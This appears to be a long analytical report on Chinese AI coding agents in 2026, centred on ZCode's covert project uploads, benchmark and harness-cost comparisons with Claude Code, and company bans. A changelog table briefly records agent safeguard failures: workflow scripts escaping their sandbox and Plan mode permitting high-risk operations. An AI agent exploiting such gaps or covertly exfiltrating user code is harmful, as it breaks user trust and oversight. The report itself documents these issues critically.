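GLM-5.2 has a context window of up to 1 million tokens, five times that of GLM-4.6, which Zhipu released in September 2025. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is about 100,000 lines of code, though the real capacity is lower because the window holds more than code. An agent could keep the shop's invoice code, checkout page and tests in the window together, and would need to summarise less often.

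Zhipu calls this context "lossless" but claims only to reduce "context drift and goal forgetting". A model can overlook a detail even when it is in the window. After a long session, the window may contain three versions of the same function, and the model may work from an old one. The programmer sees a confident answer with no warning of the mistake.

Other problems came from the harness. Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Zhipu's lists of changes, records an October fix for conversations that stopped responding when they reached the context limit. In November Zhipu fixed a bug that sometimes lost the context when the user switched models. In December ZCode began to have the model read PDFs of more than ten pages on demand, page by page, to avoid filling even its large context window with text the agent might never need.

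A full window is also slow and expensive. Zhipu recommends the million-token version of GLM-5.2 only for tasks that need it, according to Tech for Dev. Twenty turns with 900,000 tokens each would send the model 18 million tokens, which is more than the free trial allows in three days if every token counts in full.

### CodeGeeX, Huawei chips and American models

CodeGeeX is a code-completion assistant built on a model that Zhipu trained on Huawei's chips, while ZCode is a harness that works with whichever model the user connects. Training on Chinese chips is some evidence of the model's independence, but not of ZCode's.

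Techzine reported that Zhipu also trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei Ascend chips, without American hardware. That would be a much bigger achievement than CodeGeeX, but the report needs confirmation. In its own log, Zhipu advertises training on domestic chips for an image model released in January 2026 but doesn't mention it in the entry for GLM-5.2. That entry is short, so the omission does not prove Techzine wrong.

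Users can also connect ZCode to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic models with a custom API key. A Chinese company that replaced Claude Code with ZCode for the sake of self-reliance could therefore still send its code to an American supplier, unless it restricted which models its employees used. But OpenAI and Anthropic both bar customers in China, so the option is probably more useful to Zhipu's customers abroad. By November ZCode also supported Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the phone maker Xiaomi, which makes users less dependent on Zhipu.

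ZCode also has a Chinese brand name but some foreign parts. Its desktop program uses Electron, an open-source framework that includes Google's Chromium browser. ZCode depends less on Electron than it would on a hosted American model, because no American company has to answer each request.

### ZCode's uploads of whole projects

On 18 September 2026, a programmer who writes as ferstar published *Inside ZCode*, an analysis of the tool. ferstar (2026) found a 313-megabyte encrypted file containing a snapshot of a commercial project. ZCode had made the file in the background and recorded 564 failed attempts to upload it.

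The analysis of the program's code showed the procedure:

1. ZCode asked Zhipu's server for permission to upload and received a public encryption key.
2. It packed the project into an archive, leaving out some folders of standard components.
3. It encrypted the archive with a temporary key, then encrypted that key with Zhipu's public key.
4. It sent the archive directly to storage on Alibaba's cloud, which notified Zhipu when it arrived.

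Only Zhipu held the private key needed to open the archive, so the programmer could not read the encrypted file on their own disk.

Most of each archive was version history. In one snapshot of 42,411 files, the current source code and documents made up about 13 percent of the data, and nearly all the rest came from the folder where Git keeps earlier versions and cached files. If one of the online shop's programmers had saved a payment password in the code by mistake and deleted it the next day, the history would still contain the password.

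ZCode's settings did not stop the uploads. According to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), one switch only controlled whether Zhipu could train models on the data, and another only controlled whether its server indexed a snapshot after the upload. ZCode could make a snapshot before each question and after each task, and ferstar counted up to 62 in one session. Deleting the file waiting to be uploaded did not work either, because ZCode made a new one within half an hour. The blogger solved this by locking the folder so that ZCode could not write to it.

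The 313-megabyte archive apparently never reached the cloud. But the program's code showed where such files were supposed to go, and Zhipu then admitted that ZCode might have uploaded repository data.

ZCode could have exposed far more than Claude Code's marker, because it tried to send users' work. Neither company had told users what its program was doing. A DoNews writer checked ZCode's privacy policy and found that it listed only the text, files and code that users submitted in conversations. Programmers who switched from Claude Code to ZCode for privacy may have ended up with less of it.

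### Zhipu's reply

Zhipu apologised that evening. It blamed Repo Wiki, a feature that produces a guide to a codebase, like Alibaba's feature of the same name in Qoder. Zhipu said it had at first switched the feature on by default, which affected some users, and that it had fixed the problem. It also said it destroyed the data as soon as it had generated the guide's pages. It promised an outside audit and gave every user one extra reset of their weekly quota.

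Generating the guide in the cloud would explain why Zhipu's server needed the key, but not why the archives contained years of Git history or why switching off indexing did not stop the uploads. After the complaint, Zhipu stated in its documentation that Repo Wiki does not read the Git folder. That may be true of the corrected version, but it does not match the snapshots ferstar examined.

The company acted quickly once the analysis was public. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns* that it had disabled the features involved. Version 3.14.0, released on 19 September, removed Repo Wiki and the code for making and uploading snapshots, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026). Zhipu's changelog for that version refers to the issue only as "abnormal uploads in the repository wiki", listed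 among a dozen smaller fixes.

Zhipu also reported two outside checks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry that oversees the NVDB, found no data in the storage area. The security company NSFOCUS confirmed that Zhipu had deleted the area and its contents. These findings are reassuring about what remained, but they don't establish what the area used to contain or who had read it. Zhipu said it had not trained models on the data. As of 24 September, it had not published the full audit reports or explained whether anyone had decrypted or accessed the archives.

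DoNews questioned whether the uploads complied with China's Personal Information Protection Law, which requires companies to state clearly what they collect and collect only what they need. It also pointed out that an employee who accepts a consumer privacy policy has no authority to give away the employer's trade secrets. This also applies to Trae, Qoder and CodeBuddy, and is a good reason for companies to approve coding tools centrally.

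### Running ZCode on a company's own servers

After the dispute, Zhipu published ZCode's source code under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Companies can now inspect the code before installing ZCode, though it cannot prove what data earlier versions sent. Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, companies can also run it on their own hardware and connect ZCode to it.

Hardware is the difficult part of self-hosting GLM-5.2. *GLM-5*, Zhipu's download page, lists the model at 744 billion parameters. Each parameter takes two bytes in the standard format, so the weights alone need about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A compressed version needs about half as much. A large bank could afford the hardware, but most small software companies would have to keep using a hosted model.

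For hosted models, the terms depend on the service. Z.ai's general privacy policy for individual users, which dates from September 2025 and predates ZCode, allows Zhipu to collect prompts, device identifiers, IP addresses and time-zone settings. The company generally processes the data in Singapore. The accompanying agreement for businesses that use the API says that Zhipu does not store their content.

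In September 2026 Zhipu also announced that it would give users of its model platform an option to request that it keep no content. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) lists as exceptions the files and batches of requests that customers upload, and anything Zhipu keeps for legal, security or anti-abuse reasons. A company with strict confidentiality rules would have to check whether its programmers use either kind of upload.

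### ZCode from September to December

Zhipu replaced the model behind ZCode twice in five months, with GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4, which can also interpret images, in November. Like its competitors, Zhipu targeted office workers, adding a switch between Office and Coding modes in September. The table lists some of the release notes that Releasebot collected.

| Date | New features | Security changes |
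|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Workflows in which several agents share a task; Office mode | Removed the uploads of whole projects |
| 12 October | Work with the agent in Feishu group chats | Dangerous commands need confirmation even in Autonomous Mode |
| 20 October | Plugin marketplace | Fixed a flaw that could expose local files on Windows, and logs that could leak sensitive information |
| 3 November | One-click website publishing; Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Fixed a fault that could allow high-risk operations in Plan mode |
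| 13 November | Voice input; separate copies of a project for parallel tasks | Fixed a flaw that let workflow scripts escape their sandbox, the restricted area in which they run |
| 1 December | Control of the user's Chrome or Edge browser | Opening certain Git repositories no longer starts external programs |

Some of the security faults Zhipu fixed in ZCode were serious. In October, programmers could not fully rely on Plan mode, which let them review the agent's intentions first, to block risky operations. Zhipu was also adding new abilities, such as publishing websites and controlling a browser, while it was still repairing the limits on existing ones. The long list of fixes does not mean that ZCode is less safe than a tool whose maker publishes fewer details.

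## How the tools compare with Claude Code on models, tests and price, July to December 2026

By the end of 2026, the best Chinese models matched Claude on some coding tests and trailed far behind on others. The choice of harness made little difference to how many tasks an agent completed but greatly changed the cost. Chinese models were often cheaper, although a programmer who had to check more failed attempts could easily lose the saving.

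### Two coding tests with different winners

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, published results for two coding tests in October. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents do practical jobs on a command line, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first with 67 percent. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 46 percent, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro presumably scored no higher than 28 percent, since Artificial Analysis classes it as open-weight elsewhere in the same results.

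A job in Terminal-Bench succeeds if the result passes a set of automatic tests. FrontierCode has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, and an attempt succeeds only if the project's maintainer would accept the change. If an agent added discount codes to the online shop by copying the tax calculation into a second file, the invoices would be correct and the tests would pass. But a careful maintainer would reject the change because the shop would then have two tax calculations to keep up to date.

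Cognition, the American company that makes FrontierCode, also keeps the tasks private, so AI companies cannot train their models on them. Artificial Analysis ran every task three times. It used its own harness for all the models, so better software around Claude cannot explain the 18-point gap.

Moonshot ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 itself and got a slightly different order. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent, Kimi at 65.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi a higher score than Moonshot did, as 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) pointed out. On this test, at least, Moonshot had not exaggerated Kimi's score, and Kimi and Claude were about level.

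| Test, October 2026 | Who ran it | Best Chinese open-weight model | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | lower than Kimi |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Moonshot | 65.7% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 66.4% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Artificial Analysis | 28% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 46% |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | Artificial Analysis | 55 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 58 |
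| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Artificial Analysis | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 58 |

The last two rows show how much the gap between models depends on the choice of tests. The Intelligence Index combines tests of coding, office work, science and general knowledge. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it scored three points below Claude Opus 5.5 on the index. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, and the gap grew to 12 points.

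One reason is that 60 percent of the new index comes from tests with private tasks or answers. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Companies can prepare their models for a public test, and its answers can end up in the training data by accident. The new index also includes more science, where Kimi is weak. On a test of scientific work in a terminal, it scored 34 percent, compared with 59 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

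GLM-5.3, the model that Zhipu offered in ZCode from August to November, did much worse than Kimi. It scored 32 on the new index, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. The index measures much more than coding, so GLM-5.3 may be better at programming than its score suggests. Still, a programmer who replaced Claude Opus 5.5 with ZCode's standard model in October probably got a much less capable model.

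In its commentary on the October results, Artificial Analysis discusses Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, but not Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao or Tencent's Hunyuan. It found a 14-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, so Kimi's result is a poor guide to Trae with a Doubao model or CodeBuddy with Hunyuan. In August 钛媒体 had reported a smaller gap, citing the Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE for the claim that the leading Chinese models were within ten points of each other.

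### How the gap moved from July to December

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, about a week after Beijing's warning. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave it 57 on the then-current Intelligence Index, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. On a separate test of office work, K3 beat Opus 4.8 and came second only to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model. Chinese programmers got a much better domestic model just as the authorities were advising them to remove Claude Code, so it is harder to tell whether those who switched did so because of the warning or the model.

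Artificial Analysis made its index harder between July, when K3 scored 57, and October, when K3.1 Pro scored 55, so the lower score does not mean that Moonshot's models got worse. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoided this problem by using the company's Progress Index, which places old and new models on one scale. He measured a model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the day the model's weights became public.

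By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in late July. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the closed models with 368 points. K3.1 Pro had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the beginning of September.

The gap was almost the same in December as in July. It narrowed when Moonshot released a model, then widened by a day each day until the next release. If Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July as planned, K3 was about six months behind by 23 October, and K3.1 Pro was available by the end of that day. Anyone who relied on K3 that autumn had a model much further behind than it had been at release.

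Raschka's method also overstates Kimi's lag a little for programmers, who could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API from 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. For them the lag at launch was 52 days. On the other hand, Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag longer.

Other estimates are close to his. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Its index combines many benchmarks, so it also measures general ability rather than programming.

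### What an average lag hides about long tasks

A three-month lag matters little for a small bug, which an older Claude model could already fix, but it matters more for long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the difference from data collected by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's "50 percent horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

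Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. A model's horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, and for closed models it grows by a factor of 1.74 over those 4.4 months. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from before the summer, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about seven. If adding discount codes to an online shop took a person three hours, both models would probably manage it. If moving the shop to a new payment provider took a person ten hours, the closed model would succeed more than half the time and the open one less than half.

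Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, the figure drops to 13 percent. The effect is usually weaker in practice because agents can fix some of their mistakes, but it explains how two models can seem equal on short jobs and very different on a long one.

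Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in just under 11 months. This projection is uncertain, and Mozilla promotes open software. Raschka's figures for July to December show no lasting reduction in the gap.

Moonshot also reported that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent on the company's internal test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95 percent for K3. It achieved this by giving K3 much more training after the initial stage, without building a new model from scratch. Outsiders cannot check an internal test, and in its announcement Moonshot compared the new score with K3's rather than Claude's.

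### The same model in different harnesses

Programmers who compare Claude Code with a Chinese tool usually change the model and the harness at the same time. In 2026, several researchers separated the two by running the same model in different harnesses, and found that the harness rarely had a clear effect on how many tasks the model solved.

The most useful of these experiments is *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), by Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han of Shandong University. They compared Claude Code with OpenCode, an open-source agent, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model little more than a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode provide special tools for reading, searching and editing files. They also shorten the conversation when it gets too long, whereas mini-SWE-agent stops when the context window is full.

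KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) used five open models: two small versions of Qwen, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview. The tasks were 45 especially hard problems from SWE-bench Verified and 447 others. The researchers ran ten of the setups a second time, unchanged, to see how much the results varied by chance.

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent had equivalent success rates on the larger set, within a margin of five percentage points. OpenCode did somewhat worse. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed the result for a median of 13 percent of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged setup. The cost per task, however, differed by up to a factor of three.

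The test may slightly underrate Claude Code, because other companies' models have to communicate with it through a compatibility layer. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used Claude itself to compare Anthropic's own agent software with a neutral harness on 80 private tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's software solved 48.8 percent of the tasks and the neutral harness solved 50.0 percent. The sample was small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from ten points in the neutral harness's favour to 7.5 in Anthropic's. Anthropic's software did worse on tasks from real codebases and much better on programming-contest problems, but Arjmandi grouped the tasks this way after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to confirm the pattern.

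*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses. For a given model, success rates over 50 tasks differed by at most eight percentage points. Token use per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Each harness tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. OpenCode, for example, often idled until time ran out.

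Runta, a company that sells infrastructure for running agents, found similar differences with Kimi K3. In its *FrontierHarness Eval*, K3 solved 20 of 30 tasks in OpenAI's Codex, 19 in Claude Code and 17 in Kimi Code, Moonshot's own harness. A difference of two or three tasks could easily be chance, but the cost per task was $18.34 in Claude Code and $3.65 in Kimi Code.

Most of that difference came from failed attempts. A typical successful attempt cost 29 cents in Claude Code and 18 cents in Kimi Code. A stuck agent can continue for hundreds of turns, sending the whole conversation to the model each time. Suppliers also charge less for reused stored text, and Claude Code reused less of it. A Chinese programmer who had connected Claude Code to Kimi could have saved a lot of money by following Beijing's advice to uninstall it, and would probably have solved about as many problems.

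In November Runta published a much larger test, with 22 harness configurations, five open models and 27,280 runs. KIberblick's *Welcher Coding-Agent passt zu welchem Modell?* (2026) reports that the choice of model explained 92.8 percent of the variation in cost. With the same model, the most expensive harness still cost 1.8 to 5 times as much as the cheapest, and the best-value harness depended on the model.

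The harness used to matter more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion (2026)*, a survey of agent design, collects older results from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 percent of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7 percent in Anthropic's own setup, a difference of almost 11 points. The difference was about eight points for Claude Sonnet 4 and two for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The companies reported the results from their own setups, so the comparison is rough, but the trend makes sense because a better model needs less help to find the right file or recover from an error.

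A harness can still increase the success rate by having the model try several times, as Trae Agent did in 2025, but the user pays for every attempt. None of these experiments measures how easily a programmer can follow or correct an agent's work, which is much of what ByteDance and Alibaba advertise.

Arjmandi, Golev and the Shandong researchers did not test Trae, Qoder, CodeBuddy or ZCode, and Runta's first test left them out too. These experiments therefore can't show whether the four tools are unusually good or bad harnesses. But if a program as simple as mini-SWE-agent can keep up with Claude Code, the Chinese companies' products probably can too.

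### How large Chinese developers think the gap is

Tencent's Liu Yi told 数智前线 that Chinese tools have had much the same features since mid-2025, and the harness experiments support this view. FrontierCode supports his admission that no Chinese model matches Claude Opus.

The FrontierCode results also count against Raschka's earlier suspicion about GLM-5, since the best open-weight model was 18 points behind Claude even in the same harness. So the Chinese companies are unlikely to close the gap with better editors and command-line tools.

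An employee working on Huawei's coding product saw a smaller gap. He said that GLM-5.1, Zhipu's model from earlier in 2026, was already about as good as Claude Code at writing code. He thought Chinese models were still behind in reasoning, in choosing and coordinating tools, and in understanding how a project fits together. An agent needs these abilities for long tasks, so he and Liu may not disagree much in practice.

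A senior employee of Alibaba Cloud was more optimistic. He said catching up in coding was "not hard", since Kimi had quickly caught up with Zhipu, and he expected Qwen and DeepSeek to do the same. But Zhipu is also a Chinese company, and Kimi had not caught up with Anthropic. A member of the Trae team said ByteDance was training its own coding model and would improve fast. In July The Next Web wrote that the Chinese tools were "no longer obviously worse", which fits the Terminal-Bench results better than the FrontierCode results.

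Nathan Lambert was less sure that open models would keep up everywhere. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he wrote that closed labs could dominate one area, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback. The Huawei employee similarly thought Anthropic's advantage came from the data it collected through Claude Code. Lambert expected open models to spread mainly in repetitive, automated tasks.

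Developers' spending also suggests that many see a real difference, since customers of Vercel, an American platform for developers, pay for Claude even though cheaper models are available there. On 6 August, Anthropic's models accounted for 24.9 percent of the tokens on Vercel but 71.8 percent of the spending, according to 数智前线. The average token from Anthropic therefore cost nearly eight times as much as the average token from other suppliers.

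### From free use to paid plans

The Chinese tools became more expensive in the months before the warning. 钛媒体 lists the changes:

- In February 2026 Zhipu raised its API prices and ByteDance changed how it charged for Trae.
- In May Alibaba ended Qoder's long-running free offer and Tencent raised the price of its enterprise subscriptions.
- In June ByteDance introduced a paid professional plan for Doubao.
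- In July Tencent added a more expensive plan for individuals, while Moonshot reduced Kimi's free quota and changed its prices.

A programmer who left Claude Code in July had fewer free alternatives than one who left in January. ZCode was an exception, with its free trial and larger quotas.

Limited computing power was one reason for the change, at least at Moonshot. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it presented Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its capacity. New customers therefore could not benefit from the plan's low price. Moonshot reduced this problem by publishing K3's weights, which let other companies run the model on their own hardware.

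In September 2025, Zhipu's entry-level coding plan cost about a seventh as much as Claude Pro. All these changes came later, so that ratio is out of date for late 2026. Monthly prices are also difficult to compare without the quotas, since a plan at half the price costs more for the same work if its quota covers only a third as much.

Kimi K3.1 Pro had a price advantage over Claude, but not over American models in general. At launch it cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot also offered a version that was two to three times as fast for twice the price, the same as Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as the standard version of Kimi and scored 55 on the new Intelligence Index, nine points more than Kimi.

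The cost of a task depends as much on the number of tokens a model uses as on their price. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the model as slow and very wordy. The model wrote 150 million tokens during the tests for the older index, compared with a median of 87 million, and cost an average of $2.11 per task. *키미 K3.1 프로* (송, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task. Since Claude's tokens cost only twice as much, Claude must have used more of them or saved less by reusing stored text.

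Chinese models were not always cheaper. In July Kimi K3 cost more than Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's test of office work, and took nearly an hour per task. Claude users can also cut costs by having the model reason less. On the new index, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at its highest setting and $0.98 at its lowest, where it still scored 35, three points more than GLM-5.3 at its highest setting.

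### What the discount codes would cost

Suppose an agent needs 40 turns to add discount codes to the online shop. It sends the model an average of 50,000 tokens per turn, or 2 million in total, and the model writes 50,000 tokens over the whole task. At list prices, one attempt would cost $4.50 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $9.00 with Claude Opus 5.5.

Most of the input is text that the model has already received in earlier turns, and Moonshot charges 90 percent less for it. Kimi Code reused 88 percent of its input in Runta's test. At that rate, the attempt would cost $1.33 with Kimi, and $2.66 with Claude if Claude had the same discount and reuse rate. At the 68 percent that Claude Code reused in Runta's test, the attempt would cost $2.06 with Kimi, so a poor choice of harness could cancel more than half of the saving.

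These figures assume that the first attempt works. If the programmer has to retry until one does, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. The table uses Moonshot's Terminal-Bench results, where the models scored about the same, and the FrontierCode results, where Claude was clearly better. For Kimi's FrontierCode score, the table uses 28 percent, the highest it could have been.

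| Cost of adding the discount codes | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no reuse of stored text | $4.50 | $9.00 |
| One attempt, 88% of input reused | $1.33 | $2.66 |
| One success, at Terminal-Bench success rates (65.7% and 66.4%) | $2.03 | $4.01 |
| One success, at FrontierCode success rates (28% and 46%) | $4.76 | $5.79 |
| The same, plus $5 of the programmer's time per failed attempt | $17.61 | $11.66 |

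If the models are equally reliable, Kimi costs half as much as Claude. At the FrontierCode success rates it saves only about a dollar, because the programmer needs an average of 3.6 attempts with Kimi and 2.2 with Claude. If noticing each failed attempt also takes ten minutes of a programmer's time at $30 an hour, Claude becomes about $6 cheaper. Kimi stays cheaper only if the programmer can recognise and discard a failed attempt within about a minute and a half.

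Automatic tests can make it quick to check a model's code, so Kimi is a better choice for tasks with good tests, such as fixing a wrong invoice total, than for changes that a person has to read and judge. A company that pays its programmers less, or has an agent try several times overnight, would also benefit more from Kimi's lower price.

The calculation is too favorable to both models in one respect, because it treats each attempt at a task as independent of earlier ones. In the Shandong experiment, a second run of the same setup changed the result for only 13 percent of the hardest tasks. A model that fails once at a difficult task will probably fail again, and the programmer may have to finish the work by hand or try another model.

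Programmers in China depend on resellers, so Anthropic's list price is also only a rough guide to what they pay. Resellers' prices and the risk of losing an account, which benchmarks don't measure, could make Kimi the better deal even for a programmer who would choose Claude outside China.

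## What companies and developers did after the warning, July to December 2026

Analysts expected the July alert to move more Chinese companies to domestic coding tools. Several large internet companies restricted Claude, but most reportedly did so before the alert. The best-documented growth that autumn was in WorkBuddy, Tencent's agent for office workers, rather than in any of the four coding tools.

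### What the analysts expected

On 11 July, three days after the alert, Cai Peng, a cybersecurity partner at the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, predicted that more Chinese companies would abandon foreign AI tools. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) gives Cai's two reasons as growing worries about security and a "strategic imperative" for China to rely on its own technology. The second reason existed before the hidden marker in Claude Code was found, so Cai might have made much the same prediction without the alert.

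Two other analysts made similar forecasts on 3 July, in response to Alibaba's ban. Dai Kun of the research firm Forrester told Chen that more companies would reassess their reliance on foreign models and tools, so large companies would adopt Chinese coding tools faster. Guo Tao, the investor who had commented on Alibaba's motives, thought the ban might lead to many similar measures. He expected internet and technology companies to build AI development systems that they could control inside their own networks.

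A shift to Chinese tools after July would therefore also fit forecasts that did not depend on the alert. None of the three analysts gave a number or a deadline, so even a small shift would prove them right.

Dai and Guo also pointed out obstacles. Dai said suppliers had to prove that continued spending on tokens led to measurable gains. A company that removes a foreign program because of an alert may still decide that the Chinese replacement is not worth its price. Guo thought Chinese tools met international standards in code completion, bug fixes and routine projects, but still needed improvement in complex engineering and in versions that customers can install on their own machines. The lack of such versions could matter most to banks and state-owned companies that wanted to follow the NVDB's advice on core networks.

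### Orders to staff

李 (2026) reports in *消息称阿里全面禁用Claude，禁令于7月10日正式生效* that Alibaba's ban was broader than the first reports suggested and required all employees to uninstall Anthropic's products, including the Sonnet, Opus and Fable models as well as Claude Code. If so, engineers could not keep using a Claude model through another company's editor. 李 relied on an unnamed source, but 钛媒体 also describes a ban on all Anthropic products.

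Until then, Alibaba had paid for its programmers to use Claude. From the start of 2026 it gave employees a free allowance of its own models and reimbursed large sums spent on outside ones. Employees could choose between Claude, GPT and Gemini, and many programmers used several hundred dollars' worth a week. They worked with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qoder side by side.

李 writes that the ban cut off Claude, and mentions no ban on OpenAI or Google products. Some of Alibaba's programmers may therefore have moved to Codex rather than Qoder. By 李's account, the order targeted one supplier, whereas Cai had expected a general retreat from foreign tools.

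Alibaba was also in a dispute with the US government at the time. On 8 June the US Defense Department had put it on a list of Chinese military companies. Being listed is not a formal sanction, but it raised doubts about whether Alibaba could keep using advanced American technology. On 24 June, the day the press reported Anthropic's distillation accusation, Alibaba sued to have its name removed. Two weeks before the alert, it already had good reason to depend less on an American supplier.

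Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, issued a similar notice soon afterwards, according to one line in 钛媒体's article, which gives no date or terms. If the report is right, the notice would have affected employees with corporate Claude accounts. But Ant is close to Alibaba, so its decision is weak evidence of whether unrelated companies followed.

Other companies had acted earlier. On the day of the alert, Beijing Youth Daily's *工信部要求排查AI编程工具Claude Code* (2026) quoted a Tencent employee who said the company had removed Claude Code from its selection of models in November 2025. Tencent later restored it, but by then most employees were gradually moving to CodeBuddy. The newspaper also cited reports that the delivery company Meituan and the online retailer JD.com had told programmers to use Claude and other outside models less. Programmers who still needed one had to apply separately, and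 the companies now recommended their own models. All three companies declined to comment.

| Company | What it reportedly did | Timing | Did employees have a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Banned Anthropic's products at work and recommended Qoder | Notice on 2 or 3 July, in force two days after the alert | No |
| Ant Group | Issued a similar notice | Soon after Alibaba's notice | Apparently not |
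| Tencent | Removed Claude Code, then restored it | Removal in November 2025 | Yes, after the restoration |
| Meituan and JD.com | Told programmers to use fewer outside models | Before the alert | Only with permission |

Only Ant's notice could have been a response to Beijing's alert, and Ant may have been responding to Alibaba instead. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) cites Alibaba's ban as an example of how quickly a disputed warning can change a company's software policy. But the ban came before Beijing's alert, so the example fits only if eWeek means the developers' discovery in June.

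Tencent's case is the most useful for judging what programmers do when they have a choice. According to the employee, Tencent let staff connect different models and gave them free tokens, yet most chose CodeBuddy months before the alert. CodeBuddy had an advantage, since its developers worked for the same company and the temporary removal of Claude Code had given everyone a reason to try something else. The account comes from one anonymous person, but it fits the report that more than 90 percent of Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy.

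All these companies are internet businesses, and most develop their own models, so they could tell programmers to give up Claude and offer them an alternative. A provincial bank or a state-owned manufacturer would have to buy one. Such organisations are also more likely to treat a ministry's advice as an instruction, so the reports on internet companies could leave out much of the alert's effect.

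### How much a staff ban adds to a tool's figures

Alibaba's order would hardly change Qoder's number of registered users. 钛媒体 says that large internet companies each employ more than ten thousand programmers. If 10,000 programmers at Alibaba had opened their first Qoder accounts in July, Qoder's total of 5 million registered users would have grown by 0.2 percent. Even all 131,462 of Alibaba's full-time employees would have added less than 3 percent. Many of the programmers already had accounts because they used Qoder alongside Claude Code.

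The order could have a larger effect on Qoder's usage. If 10,000 programmers had each spent $300 a week on outside models, Alibaba would have reimbursed $156 million a year, nearly three times IDC's estimate of China's whole market for AI coding tools in 2025. The real sum is unknown, but moving even a tenth of that work to Qoder would have required a lot of computing power.

IDC would not have counted any of this use as revenue, because its ranking excludes tools that a company builds and uses itself. A staff ban can therefore increase Qoder's traffic without changing its sales or market share.

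### Figures for the four coding tools

The user numbers that Chinese media published in July and August mostly predated the alert. 陈 dates Qoder's 5 million users to May 2026, so that total excludes anyone who switched because of the alert. On 1 August, 钛媒体 was still comparing the tools using IDC's 2025 revenue figures and Analysys's June visit counts. On 7 August, 数智前线 reported that Trae had about 8 million users in June, and noted that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had never disclosed revenue from their coding products.

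Tencent's third-quarter results (2026), published on 18 November, cover the first full quarter after the alert. They report more than 10 million daily users for WorkBuddy but give no figures for CodeBuddy, which they mention only in a footnote listing new AI products.

| Tool | Figure from before the alert | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| Trae | About 8 million users, June | 数智前线 repeated the June figure on 7 August |
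| Qoder | More than 5 million users, May | 钛媒体 on 1 August relied on 2025 revenue and on June visits to QoderWork |
| CodeBuddy | 6.9% of revenue in IDC's 2025 ranking | Tencent named it in its November results without a figure |
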